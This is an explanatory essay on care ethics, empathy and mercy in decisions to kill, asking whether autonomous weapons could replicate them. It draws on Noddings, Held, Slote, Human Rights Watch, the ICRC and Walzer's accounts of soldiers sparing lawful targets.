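# Care ethics, empathy and mercy in decisions to kill, and whether autonomous weapons could replicate them

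## The terms and the argument in outline

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One objection to such weapons is that a decision to kill needs a person who can feel for the one about to die and is free to spare him, so people should never hand the decision to a machine. This objection is closely related to care ethics, the moral theory that starts from relationships, dependence and attentive response to particular people rather than from impartial rules. It also draws on much older ideas about compassion and mercy. Critics of the objection reply that pity stops few killings in war while fear and anger cause many, and some think software could provide the same restraint without pity.

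Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early statement of the objection, illustrates the dispute with a child who points a gun in a combat zone. A robot might shoot the child, perhaps lawfully. A human soldier would have the same permission to fire, but he might think of his own children, hold fire, and try to capture the child or advance by another route. However, a frightened soldier may shoot at once, whereas engineers can build a robot that takes no account of its own survival, a point Human Rights Watch partly concedes.

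Care ethics and the campaign against autonomous weapons developed separately. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, the theory took shape in the 1980s, when the psychologist Carol Gilligan criticized Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. The scale ranked reasoning from universal principles highest, and girls scored lower on it than boys. Nel Noddings published *Caring* in 1984, Sara Ruddick based a politics of peace on the experience of mothering, and Virginia Held and Michael Slote later applied the theory to violence. The campaign against autonomous weapons dates from November 2012, when *Losing Humanity* appeared. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* calls it the first major civil society report on the topic. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in 2013, and since 2014 governments have discussed the weapons under the Convention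 on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to A News's *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Care, empathy and mercy

Gilligan's best-known illustration comes from Kohlberg's own studies. The researchers asked children whether a man called Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. Jake treated the question as something like a math problem and concluded that Heinz should steal the drug because life outranks property. Amy worried that Heinz would go to prison and leave his wife with a new problem, and she trusted the druggist to help once someone had explained the situation to him. Gilligan held that Amy's way of reasoning was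 as legitimate as Jake's. Joan Tronto, a political theorist, later divided care into attentiveness to need, willingness to take responsibility for it, competence in meeting it, and responsiveness to the other person's position as that person sees it.

Care ethicists disagree about whether care is a feeling. Slote identifies it with an empathic motive, while Held describes it as a kind of social relation rather than a disposition such as compassion. On Slote's account, an autonomous weapon lacks a motive that a soldier might have, whereas on Held's it lacks a relationship, which a soldier may not have with a stranger in his rifle sight either.

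The word "empathy" is also used loosely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* notes that it often means gathering information about another person's experience in a fairly neutral way, while "sympathy" implies a response such as compassion or pity. This report distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something because another person feels it. Compassion, which psychologists also call empathic concern, is concern for someone's suffering and a wish to relieve it.

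Each can occur without the others. A skilled torturer has cognitive empathy, since he must know what his prisoner dreads most, but no compassion. A man in a panicking crowd catches the fear around him without knowing who is afraid or of what. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume distinguished this contagion from sympathy proper, in which one conceives of the feeling as belonging to somebody else. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite pass by a traveller whom thieves have beaten. On one reading, they felt his distress and avoided him because it overwhelmed them, which would be affective empathy without a wish to help strong enough to act on. A paramedic can feel compassion for an unconscious man who has no feelings at that moment for her to share.

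Mercy is choosing, out of concern for a person, not to harm them when one has the power and permission to do so. A guard who refrains from shooting his prisoner shows no mercy in this sense, because he had no permission to shoot. A sniper who holds fire only to keep his position hidden does not show mercy either. Compassion does not guarantee mercy, because a soldier may pity a man and still shoot him.

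The last term in this group is functional empathy, which is behaviour that does what empathy does, whether or not anything is felt. For example, a weapon might have software that blocks fire at anyone who looks younger than fifteen. If the software judged ages correctly, the weapon would spare the child in the Human Rights Watch case. But nobody on the scene would have felt anything for him, and any concern would have come from programmers who wrote a rule about children in general and never saw this one. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has tried to build restraint into weapon software, and much of the dispute is about whether such restraint would be an adequate substitute for a soldier's.

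### What the weapons do and what the law allows

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised target profile. In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) notes that the user therefore cannot determine in advance whom or what it will hit, or exactly when or where. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses the target and fires.

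Many writers sort weapons by whether a human is in the loop (the weapon fires only on a human command), on the loop (a human supervises and can override it) or out of the loop (it needs no human input). The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between the last two as a matter of degree. A commander who switches on a sentry gun can also switch it off, but he cannot watch and react as fast as the gun does. The UN expert group's draft text (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) would still count a weapon as autonomous if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets in advance, so the imaginary weapon that spares children would qualify.

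Campaigners want a treaty to guarantee meaningful human control, which would require that people know enough about each use of force, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for it.

Existing missile defences, armed drones and munitions that circle in search of a target have varying degrees of autonomy, within limits on target type, area and time, according to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people, although an ICRC official said that autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred because, as A News noted in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information does not always show how far a human took part in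 an attack.

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, govern whom one may attack in armed conflict and how. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and forbids them to target civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Another rule protects anyone hors de combat, which means out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. The law also prohibits "no quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people would endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants and might violate that prohibition.

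A combatant without these protections is a lawful target, meaning that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack him but do not require it. Kevin Jon Heller stresses in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that a soldier may kill an enemy combatant anywhere and at any time unless the enemy is hors de combat. Heller, a professor of international law who defends autonomous weapons against most of their critics, is responding to the philosopher Peter Asaro, who reads the law itself as requiring combatants to apply compassion. Heller thinks sparing a lawful target is an ethical decision, not a legal one, and he points out that many critics of the weapons agree.

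If so, mercy is restraint beyond what the law of war requires. By contrast, under the UN standards that Human Rights Watch reviews, police officers may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, so the law already requires of them much of the restraint that it leaves to a soldier's conscience.

### The argument in steps

Reduced to its skeleton, the argument runs as follows.

1. To kill a person rightly, one needs a certain sensitivity to him.
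2. Machines lack that sensitivity.
3. So machines should not decide to kill.

The argument depends heavily on how much sensitivity its first step requires. Human Rights Watch requires whoever kills to understand what a human life is worth and what it means to lose one. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions when the campaign began, wanted a human being to decide afresh each time whether to use force. The political theorist Alex Leveringhaus asks only that somebody at the point of firing remain free not to pull the trigger. A stricter version, which requires the killer to feel for each person he kills, would also condemn much of the killing done by humans. Heller makes this point with the example of a bombardier at 25,000 feet, to whom compassion is irrelevant. Leveringhaus's version avoids this problem because the bombardier can still refuse to release the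 bomb, but Leveringhaus then has to explain why a freedom that few soldiers use should matter so much.

The second step concerns what machines lack, which depends on what is meant by empathy. Human Rights Watch cites the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who argues that robots, having no living bodies, cannot feel pain and so cannot empathise with a human being's pain. Her argument concerns affective empathy. It does not rule out software that infers from a man's face or movements that he is terrified. Such a machine would be in something like the torturer's position, because it would recognise the man's terror without being moved by it. Nor does her argument apply to functional empathy, which may be enough for a person who cares only about what the weapon does.

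Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the machine makes the decision to kill. Heller denies that it does. He argues that a weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so when it kills, the people who chose which targets it would engage have decided to kill. Those people could then have the sensitivity. Heller quotes the ICRC's answer that whoever activates the weapon has in mind only something like "armoured vehicles fitting this technical signature", in a certain area over a certain number of hours, and so arguably does not apply his intent to each attack. Heller responds that the same is true of a homing torpedo, which goes after any submarine within range, and of barrage fire, which fills an area without aiming at anyone in particular.

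These examples show that armies have long attacked targets they could not specify, but they are less useful for understanding mercy. The soldier in the Human Rights Watch case holds fire because he sees a particular child, whereas a programmer can show mercy only to a category of people.

### Outcomes and principle

Critics of autonomous weapons often give two reasons in the same document why killing should require sensitivity. The outcome argument is that empathy and mercy matter because killing without them causes more wrongful or needless death. The in-principle argument is that killing without empathy or the possibility of mercy is wrong even if it causes less death. Philosophers call the first kind of objection consequentialist and the second deontological.

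*Losing Humanity* argues mainly from outcomes. It says that compassion is a check on the killing of civilians, and that a dictator who commands robots need not fear that his troops will refuse to fire on their own people. These claims can be tested. Laboratory experiments can measure whether people who empathise with someone are less willing to harm him. Records from war can show how often soldiers hold back and how often rage or panic leads them to kill. Trials of weapon software can show how reliably it holds fire. The evidence must compare whole forces, not just show that pity has saved somebody, because human soldiers bring fear and anger to war as well as pity.

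Heller argues that compassion cannot protect civilians who are killed by mistake, and cites an estimate by Gregory McNeal that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. The argument seems right for most such cases, unless reluctance to kill also makes a soldier look longer before he fires, which the estimate does not measure. The outcome argument is harder to make for sparing enemy combatants. Their deaths are not wrongful in law, and sparing one of them can lead to other deaths, as a British sergeant feared when his men chose not to shoot a German soldier at Anzio in the Second World War.

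The in-principle argument does not depend on casualty figures. If a weapon killed fewer civilians and fewer soldiers than any human force could, the outcome argument would favour the weapon, but the in-principle argument would still apply. Human Rights Watch takes this position in its 2025 report, arguing that the objection based on human dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

Facts still have some bearing on the in-principle view. If soldiers seldom weigh the life they are about to take, they too break a rule that killers must do so, and the rule's defenders have to accept that result or weaken the rule. It also matters whether a machine could ever have empathy, since one that did would meet the demand. Surveys can show how many people share the judgement, though a majority can be wrong about what is permissible. The rest is argument about cases and about the lives that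 might be lost. Anyone who holds the in-principle view while granting that the weapons might save lives must be willing to let some people die so that humans make the decisions to kill. Human Rights Watch largely avoids this question because it considers an error-free weapon extremely unlikely. Heyns faced it more directly, holding that a machine could not do justice to the gravity of the decision even if it was more accurate than a human being.

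## What care ethics says about killing

Care ethicists have no agreed rule about killing. The founders of care ethics wrote mostly about parents, nurses, teachers and friends, and few of their examples involve weapons. They share a distrust of settling moral questions by applying a general rule to a category of people, which is roughly what an autonomous weapon does when it matches a man to a target profile. Care ethicists disagree about killing by human beings, and whether their distrust of general rules amounts to an objection to autonomous weapons depends partly on their views about that.

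### Ruddick, Noddings and Held on violence

Ruddick started from the work of mothers. In *Maternal Thinking* (1989) she held that anyone who raises a child, man or woman, has to keep the child alive, help it grow and make it fit for the society around it. She argued that this work teaches habits of thought, including attending to one vulnerable body at a time and managing conflict without injuring weaker people. Military thinking, in Ruddick's view, depends on the opposite habit. Soldiers and strategists speak of causes, forces and "the enemy", and these abstractions hide the bodies that weapons injure. She claimed that the habits of maternal work could support a politics of peace if people extended them to other people's children, though she did not think mothers were peaceful by nature, since many have willingly sent their sons to war.

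Ruddick also thought that force achieves less than its supporters think. In *Ethical Encounters*, an essay on counterinsurgency, Terry quotes her later remark that destruction can shock people but that compelling their will is "subtle, ultimately cooperative work". This is a claim about outcomes, so evidence from a war could support or refute it. The case against abstraction is harder to assess, because abstractions such as "civilian" and "hors de combat" also protect people, including prisoners whose guards have good reason to hate them.

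For Noddings, morality begins when two people meet. In *Complexity in Caring and Empathy*, Noddings (2010) writes that the carer usually attends to the other person, comes to feel something close to what he feels, puts her own purposes aside for a time (which Noddings calls motivational displacement), and responds. Her attention must be receptive, unlike that of a student who listens only for what will be in the test. A stranger who is physically present has a claim to this response because he addresses the carer directly. If she feels no inclination to help him, she should act as if she did, which Noddings calls ethical caring. Noddings gives the hard case of a violent criminal who shows no remorse and blames his victim. A carer will probably not feel with such a man, but she will not allow anyone to inflict pain on him deliberately.

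Noddings discussed killing directly in her book *Caring*, in a passage she quotes again in *Two Concepts of Caring* (1999). A carer considers sacrificing one member of a group to save several others. She thinks of choosing a sick, unmarried man who will not struggle and will probably die on the journey home anyway. She thinks she might be able to do it if she avoids his eyes. But as she reaches toward him, she senses his life, fear, trust and hope, and she stops: "My long practice in receiving holds me back." Noddings declines to turn this into a principle. She admits that someone else might call it a lack of guts, and she thinks nobody should judge people who face such choices. By 2010 she accepted one absolute prohibition, on deliberately inflicting pain. This rules out torture but not killing, since a death can be painless.

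Her account explains why a person with certain habits might be unable to kill someone within reach. It offers less guidance to a soldier deciding whether he may fire, and it is unclear what it offers someone who will never see the man he kills.

Held's approach is less personal. In a 2010 article she asks whether the ethics of care can handle violence, and her answer relies mainly on prevention and law. In *Care and Justice in the Global Context* (2004), she expects fewer people to turn to crime if they receive better care as children, and states to fight less if their citizens have ties across borders. In the meantime, she thinks it more caring to accept legal restraints on force than to disregard them. She thinks some enforcement may always be necessary, between states as well as within them, but that international bodies should carry it out rather than superpowers acting alone. She also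 warns that a state with overwhelming force may be unable to resist using it. Terry quotes her recommendation in the 2010 article that we "restrain rather than destroy those who become violent".

Held therefore does not reject all use of force, and neither does Tronto, who asked in a 2008 essay whether peacekeeping is a form of care work. By Tronto's standards, peacekeeping would have to be well-intentioned, competent and responsive, so an army that bombed the wrong village would have failed at care whatever its motives. *Protecting the World* (2013), an article on humanitarian intervention, examines both thinkers and warns of the harm done when states treat themselves as exceptions to international law. It draws on a rereading of Tronto to propose that an ethic of care can avoid that harm.

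### Slote's test for wrong acts

Slote offers a criterion for which acts are wrong, something other care ethicists mostly avoid. In his *Précis of “The Ethics of Care and Empathy”*, Slote (2010) argues that care has to account for all of morality, including justice and rights, whereas many care ethicists treat it as a supplement to them. By empathy he means affective empathy.

Slote (2007, quoted in Cottingham's *Empathy and Ethics*, 2010) holds that an act is wrong if and only if it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others in the person who does it. Many people's empathy falls short of this standard. A gangster may love his own children and feel nothing for the strangers he kills, and on this view his killings are wrong because a person with fully developed empathy would have felt for the strangers too. Slote takes his account of how empathy develops from the psychologist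 Martin Hoffman. On Hoffman's account, when a child hurts another child, a parent draws attention to the pain, the child feels bad, and after several such occasions the child becomes resistant to causing harm.

Slote does not want people to consult the criterion before they act. In *Caring versus the Philosophers* (1999) he compares it to the principle of self-defence. A man attacked with a meat cleaver may kill his attacker to save his own life, and nobody expects him to consult his conscience first. Others can apply the principle afterwards. In the same way, a good person attends directly to other people's well-being, and the criterion is for judging what she did.

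The same 1999 essay uses two cases to show what the theory has to explain. In the first, a woman can rescue either one person she loves or six others she loves. Most people think she should rescue the six and let the one die. In the second, she can save the six only by killing the one. Saving the six leaves one person dead in both cases, but few people would seriously consider killing the one. Someone who counts only deaths has no reason to treat the cases differently.

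On Slote's later theory, the woman in the rescue case shows no lack of empathy if she chooses the six, because she has to let somebody die either way and her concern for six people outweighs her concern for one. In the killing case she would have to cause the death herself. Slote holds that a person with fully developed empathy recoils more strongly from causing harm than from allowing it, just as she responds more strongly to suffering she sees than to suffering she only hears about. Killing the one would show that the woman's recoil was missing or too weak, which is a defect in empathic concern, so by the criterion the killing would be wrong. Slote accepts that it could be permissible if it saved enough lives.

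Slote argues that the woman's feelings need not depend on a rule against killing. He gives the example of an uncle who hates his three nephews. All three want to go to medical school, and a kind neighbour will pay unless he thinks the uncle will. If the uncle helps the eldest, the neighbour will spend his money elsewhere and the two younger boys will get nothing. Helping the eldest would therefore do the nephews the most harm. But the uncle cannot bear to do anything that would earn the boy's gratitude, so he refuses, and his nephews end up better off overall. There is no moral rule of hatred for him to follow, so his refusal must come from the hatred itself. Slote concludes that love can also disregard the overall outcome without relying on a moral rule.

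The story shows that a feeling need not aim to maximize or minimize a total, but not that love in particular makes people recoil from killing. A desperate mother might kill one of her children to save the others because she loves them. Slote must also claim that such a mother's empathy is incomplete, which his critics doubt.

In a review of *The Ethics of Care and Empathy*, Blum thinks Slote has misidentified the recoil people feel at the thought of doing harm themselves. Empathy is directed at the victim's suffering, which is the same whoever causes it. Someone who flinches at the thought of doing the harm herself is troubled by her own part in it, which is closer to guilt. The objection seems correct as a description of the feeling. Slote's own account of how children learn to resist harming others begins with what he calls a rudimentary guilt. He could reply that this guilt grows out of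 empathy, but then empathy alone would not distinguish killing from letting die.

In *Is Empathy All We Need?*, Baier (2010) raises the case of a ruthless killer whose victim dies painlessly and without expecting it. The victim feels no distress that anyone could share, yet the killing still chills us. Slote has a partial answer, because he allows empathy with a person's situation as well as with his feelings. We can feel for a man who does not yet know he has terminal cancer. The same reasoning would apply to a soldier killed in his sleep by a missile.

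Baier's other objection is harder to answer. She says that Slote explains why some wrongs are worse than others but never explains which harms are wrongs. The problem is acute in war, where the law permits attacking a conscript but not a shopkeeper, even if both are equally frightened and have equally devoted families. Empathy does not seem to explain this distinction. Baier suggests reading Slote as making a weaker claim, that lack of empathy makes a wrong act worse but is not what makes it wrong. This makes his theory more plausible, but anyone who wants to show that killing without empathy is wrong would need another argument.

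Noddings agrees with Slote that caring can by itself keep a person from killing one to save many, but she thinks he uses the word "empathy" to cover too much. Like Held, she finds the value of care mainly in the relation rather than in the carer's motive. Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, objects that autistic people can act well or badly despite difficulties with empathy. Slote (2010), in *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier*, answers that trouble reading social cues is different from an inability to feel. He says that many autistic people may well feel bad about a harm once somebody explains it to them, while psychopaths read other people well and feel nothing for them.

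### Killing from a distance

If wrongness depends on empathy, and empathy is stronger for people we can see, then killing from far away might be less wrong. Slote at first accepted something close to this. In his 2007 book, he discussed the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers shot Vietnamese villagers at close range. He wrote that we are more horrified by men who gunned down children than by men who killed children from the air and never saw them, because the gunmen showed a greater lack of empathy.

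Cottingham accepts the difference in horror but denies that it justifies judging the acts differently. Because soldiers can now kill from a safe distance, he distrusts the intuition that the bomber does something less grave. Slote largely concedes the point in his reply, saying that the philosopher Rita Manning has persuaded him that the matter is more complicated and that he no longer knows what to say about killing in wartime.

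The admission matters for autonomous weapons because their users are even further from the people they kill. A bomber pilot at least chooses where to drop the bomb. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will hit, or when, so he has hardly any reluctance to overcome. If we measured wrongness by that reluctance, we would judge him more leniently than an infantryman. Blum describes almost the same situation without mentioning weapons. He imagines ordering someone to harm a third person and asking not to hear whether or how it happened. This distances the person who gives the order from the harm but does not reduce his responsibility. That seems right, and it means that how wrong it is to cause a harm does not depend on how immediate the harm is.

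Slote might try to fix the theory by requiring more empathy, which is how he answers Driver's worry that empathy favours people we know. A person with fully developed empathy would presumably feel for people under a bomb as well as for people in front of a rifle. But Slote also holds that ignoring someone whose trouble we can see is worse than ignoring someone whose trouble we merely know about. If distance matters to our duty to rescue, he needs to explain why it shouldn't matter when we kill.

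His remarks on exhausted nurses suggest a better repair. A nurse who has never heard of compassion fatigue has an excuse the first time it makes her neglect a patient. After that she has none, because a caring person who knew about the danger would take steps against it. Similarly, an army that knows its methods dull empathy could be at fault for arranging to kill from where nobody can feel anything, rather than for the missing feeling at the moment of the strike. Whether distance really dulls empathy is a question for experiments. The repair would also cast suspicion on long-range artillery and high-altitude bombing, but it would not condemn every commander, since some choose distance only to keep their own soldiers alive.

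### The case against autonomous weapons

A care ethicist could assemble an argument against autonomous weapons from these materials.

1. Anyone who holds another person's life in his hands owes that person attention and a response.
2. He may kill the person only after giving that attention, and only if he finds no less violent way to stop him.
3. Attention of this kind is open, so that what he notices about the person can change what he intends to do.
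4. When an autonomous weapon strikes, nobody gives this attention to the person it kills.
5. So people who use such weapons against human beings fail to give them what they owe them.

The second premise draws on Held's preference for restraining violent people over destroying them, and on the work on counterinsurgency by the philosopher Daniel Levine, which Terry adopts. Levine asks soldiers for attentiveness, restraint and creativity. Attentiveness means real openness to how other people, including insurgents, see the situation. Restraint means avoiding violence where possible, even if this puts the soldiers at more risk and even when enemies are fully responsible for the threat they pose. Creativity means looking for leverage that does not require force. These demands go well beyond the laws of war, and a defender of the premise has to accept that most killing in battle would not meet them.

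The third premise comes from Noddings's distinction between receptive attention and attention that serves a goal one already has. A sensor that compares a shape with a target profile resembles the student listening for what will be on the test. In *Empathy and Jus in bello*, Cutright makes a related criticism of how armies teach military ethics, arguing that no checklist of moral rules can cover the unforeseen and fast-moving circumstances of war. Cutright still values rules, partly because reflecting on them matters to a soldier's moral well-being. A better checklist might reduce a weapon's mistakes, but it would not satisfy the premise, which concerns what the attacker is open to rather than how often he is right.

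The fourth premise seems true of existing weapons, since neither their users nor their programmers attend to the individuals the weapons strike. It would be false if a machine could itself attend to them in the required way, which depends on whether a machine could have empathy.

The first premise is the weakest. Noddings derives the duty to respond from an encounter, and the commander who activates an autonomous weapon never encounters its target. On a strict reading of her theory, he has not ignored a claim on him, because nobody has made one. Her distinction between "caring for" a person and "caring about" people in general offers a reply. Noddings writes that it is impossible to care for everyone, but that caring about strangers matters morally because it helps create the conditions in which caring for them can flourish. A government that cared about enemy soldiers in this sense would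 try to keep encounters possible, and replacing its own soldiers with autonomous weapons eliminates those encounters. The argument then supports a policy about how to fight, but it no longer shows that each use of the weapon wrongs its victim.

Slote's theory, by contrast, provides no objection to autonomous weapons as such. He judges acts by the motives they express, and a weapon that feels nothing has no motives. Only the people who build, buy and activate it can show a lack of empathic concern, and for some that lack may be serious. But a commander could fully meet Slote's standard if he used an autonomous weapon because he honestly expected it to kill fewer civilians than his frightened young soldiers would.

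The works described above by Ruddick, Held, Noddings and Slote predate the campaign against autonomous weapons, which began in 2012, and none discusses these weapons. Terry wrote later, but about soldiers among civilians, and mentions drones only in passing. The five-step argument is therefore a reconstruction from their views on other subjects.

The campaign's leading critics of autonomous weapons draw on some of the same intuitions, but Human Rights Watch bases its objection in principle on human dignity, and Heyns bases his on the gravity of the decision. Neither argument needs the claim that morality begins in relationships. An argument from dignity also avoids the objection that care is partial, because every human being has dignity regardless of who kills them or what the killer feels. That leaves open what respect for dignity requires of the killer.

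### Partiality, protection and strangers

Slote says that empathy works "partialistically", favouring some people over others. In war it tends to favour one's own side. Baier recalls Hume's observation that we call an enemy general's treachery perfidy and our own general's treachery policy. She adds that the Scythians admired large collections of scalps and presumably felt more for fellow Scythians than for the people they scalped. A society can shape whom its members empathise with, and armies have an interest in doing so.

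Partiality can even count in favour of autonomous weapons. A commander who cares deeply about his soldiers has a strong reason to send a machine into a building instead of a nineteen-year-old he knows, whose parents he may have met. The enemy inside is a stranger who wants to kill that soldier. If special relationships carry moral weight, as care ethicists insist, then the commander's relationship with his soldiers is a moral reason to send the machine.

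Slote's answer to the general worry about biased empathy is a deeper education in empathy. He expects people educated this way to still prefer their own group but also to feel substantial concern for outsiders, which he thinks may be enough for moral decency. He also concedes that people naturally feel less concern for those who have harmed them or their friends. On his view, this does not mean their empathy is defective, and it may even justify some forms of retaliation. This concession is awkward in war, because a soldier who has just lost a friend to enemy fire could feel very little for the next enemy he meets and still satisfy the criterion.

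Racial bias poses a related difficulty. Slote treats it as a product of upbringing that has no place in fully developed empathy. Blum points out that a critic can say the same about our preference for people near us, which Slote wants to keep.

Held's view better protects an enemy whom nobody on the other side cares about. She denies that impartial rules always take priority over caring relationships, but she gives justice priority within the domain of law, so the laws of war would protect him. His protection would then come from law rather than care, however, and a machine that reliably obeyed the law would protect him equally well. Levine's argument stays within care ethics because it relies on a virtue of restraint, by which soldiers should accept extra danger for the sake of people who are not their own. It is less clear that a commander may accept that danger on his soldiers' behalf.

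A second objection is that care sometimes requires killing. A person who loves a child will kill the man who is about to murder it if she must. Slote allows that killing a threatening lover may be acceptable, and Held's international police would presumably be armed. Once care can justify killing, it can justify using whatever weapon best protects the people under threat. A care ethicist can answer that the aim of protection also limits force, because the defender's reason to use it ends when the threat does. But this limit does not require that a human being be the one who stops.

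The objection is stronger when the weapon's benefits are statistical. Slote discusses a choice between spending money to rescue trapped miners and spending it on safety equipment that would save more lives in future. He thinks empathy leads us to rescue the miners, unless the number of future lives is enormously greater. The child with a gun whom a soldier might pity is like the miners, and a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would be like the safety equipment, because nobody could name the civilians it had saved. In care ethics, or at least in Slote's version, the child gets extra weight, but enough unnamed civilians could outweigh him. Cottingham complains that this amounts to counting lives and has little to do with empathy. Slote denies it, but either way, a critic of the weapons who reasons as Slote does cannot ignore evidence about how many people they would kill or save.

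Care ethicists extend the theory beyond friends and family to strangers, so it can apply to an enemy soldier, although it may seem absurd to say that he is in anyone's care. Slote and Held both recognise a general concern for human beings alongside the intense concern we feel for people we know. Noddings requires us to meet even an unappealing stranger prepared to care. She also holds that caring is complete only when the other person responds in some way, and combat leaves an enemy few ways to respond. One is to surrender by dropping his rifle and raising his hands. He is then addressing whoever is aiming at him, and on Noddings's account that person now owes him an answer. Her theory is much less definite about what anyone owes him before he surrenders, when he is a stranger trying to kill.

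## Mercy towards a lawful target

Soldiers have sometimes chosen not to shoot an enemy who had not surrendered and whom they could lawfully kill. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, collected five such episodes from soldiers' writings under the heading "Naked Soldiers". Critics of autonomous weapons often cite them as examples of the mercy that would disappear from war if machines did the killing.

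### The naked soldiers

The best-known example comes from the Spanish Civil War. Orwell (1943) recalls in *Looking back on the Spanish war* that he had gone out to snipe at the enemy trenches when a man jumped up and ran along the parapet in full view, probably carrying a message to an officer. The man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admits that he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards, but says he held back partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", and this man was visibly a fellow creature. Orwell was not a pacifist, and in the same essay he describes war as evil but often the lesser evil.

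In the First World War, the poet Robert Graves saw a German through his telescopic sight, taking a bath behind the lines. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, a better shot, who killed the German. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer, was lying close to an Austrian trench with a young Austrian officer in his sights. The Austrian lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too. He thought that leading a hundred men against another hundred was war, but that picking out one man and shooting him was more like murder.

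At Anzio in 1944, a group of British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring day too much to notice that he had walked into their line of fire. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away instead. Heller recounts that their sergeant said they should have killed the man, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

Walzer grants that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill men who are bathing or smoking. But he thinks that refusals to kill such men reflect something central to the moral conventions of war, because to say that someone has a right to life is to recognise a fellow creature whose person is as valuable as one's own.

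If mercy is concern for the person in the sights, Graves showed little of it. He avoided killing the German himself, but the man still died. Blum's objection to Slote applies here too, since distaste for one's own part in a killing is different from concern for the victim. The soldiers at Anzio are a better example, because they made sure that their German got away and accepted some danger to themselves in doing so.

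In *Self-Defense, Pacifism, and the Possibility of Killing* (1983), the philosopher Cheyney Ryan used Orwell's story to explain the pacifist's outlook. On his account, killing someone requires a certain distance from him, and a word like "Fascist" helps to create it. The trousers destroyed that distance. The man was still part of the enemy's war effort, but Orwell could no longer see him only as that. Ryan's pacifist cannot create the distance, or does not want to.

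This describes Lussu well too. But being unable to do something does not show that one ought not to do it. A medical student who cannot bring herself to make her first cut into a patient would be wrong to conclude that the cut is immoral. For Ryan's account to support mercy, the soldier must have noticed something true that bears on what he should do. Arguably he has, since the man with the trousers was a fellow creature all along and the label had made that easy to forget. That fact may not outweigh the reasons for shooting him, and Orwell does not claim that it always would.

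### What mercy requires

Philosophers who write about mercy usually have punishment in mind. Jean Hampton, who wrote *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988) with Jeffrie Murphy, describes mercy as reducing or suspending a wrongdoer's deserved punishment out of pity and compassion. In his chapters, Murphy discusses a puzzle that troubled the medieval theologian Anselm, who asked how God could be both just and merciful.

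Suppose a thief seems to deserve five years in prison and the judge gives him two. If she has found something that reduces his guilt, for example that a gang had threatened his children, then he never deserved five years and her sentence is just. If she has found nothing like that, she has given him less than justice requires, which is a failure in someone whose job is to do justice. Mercy therefore seems to be either ordinary justice or a kind of injustice.

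Murphy avoids the problem by considering people who hold a right of their own. A creditor may insist on repayment or forgive the debt. If he forgives it out of compassion, he wrongs nobody and does more than justice requires of him. A judge is in a different position because the sentence is not hers to waive.

Two other philosophers bring mercy closer to justice. Claudia Card, in *On Mercy* (1972), argues that an offender can deserve mercy, though he has no right to it, if his misfortunes mean that the punishment would make him suffer much more than his character warrants. In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), Martha Nussbaum traces the idea to Aristotle and Seneca. She connects mercy with a willingness to learn a wrongdoer's whole story before deciding how harshly to treat him, much as a reader follows a character in a novel.

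None of this applies directly to war, because an enemy soldier is not awaiting punishment and may have done nothing wrong. The soldiers at Anzio also knew nothing of the German's story, since they saw him for only a few minutes. They were permitted to kill him and chose not to, which makes them more like Murphy's creditor than his judge. Sparing the German did him no injustice, and if he had no right to be spared, it was more than justice required.

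The comparison fails in one respect, because a creditor gives away only his own money, whereas the men at Anzio made everyone else in the trench less safe as well as themselves. They were more like trustees who forgive a debt owed to the trust. The sergeant made this kind of complaint, and it means that mercy in war can wrong a soldier's comrades, though not the man who is spared.

A soldier can show mercy in war only if he has the power and permission to kill and sees some reason to shoot. Without such a reason, he gives nothing up by holding his fire. Murphy thinks nobody is ever owed mercy. If he is right, we can still think badly of a person who never shows any, just as we think badly of a rich man who never gives to charity even though no particular beggar has a claim on his money.

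Mercy can also be arbitrary. A soldier may spare a messenger who is struggling with his trousers and shoot another who is properly dressed. Soldiers will tend to notice the humanity of people who look like them, so letting them choose whom to spare also lets them discriminate. Such unequal treatment would be a scandal in criminal sentencing. It is less clearly unjust in war, because the man who is shot had no right to be spared, but it is still a reason not to idealize soldiers' discretion.

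### The line between mercy and law

None of Walzer's naked soldiers was hors de combat. A soldier taking a bath has not surrendered, and the law permits attacking him, just as it permits attacking soldiers asleep in their barracks. If the German at Anzio had noticed the British and raised his hands, shooting him would have been a crime, and by holding fire the British would have been obeying the law rather than showing mercy.

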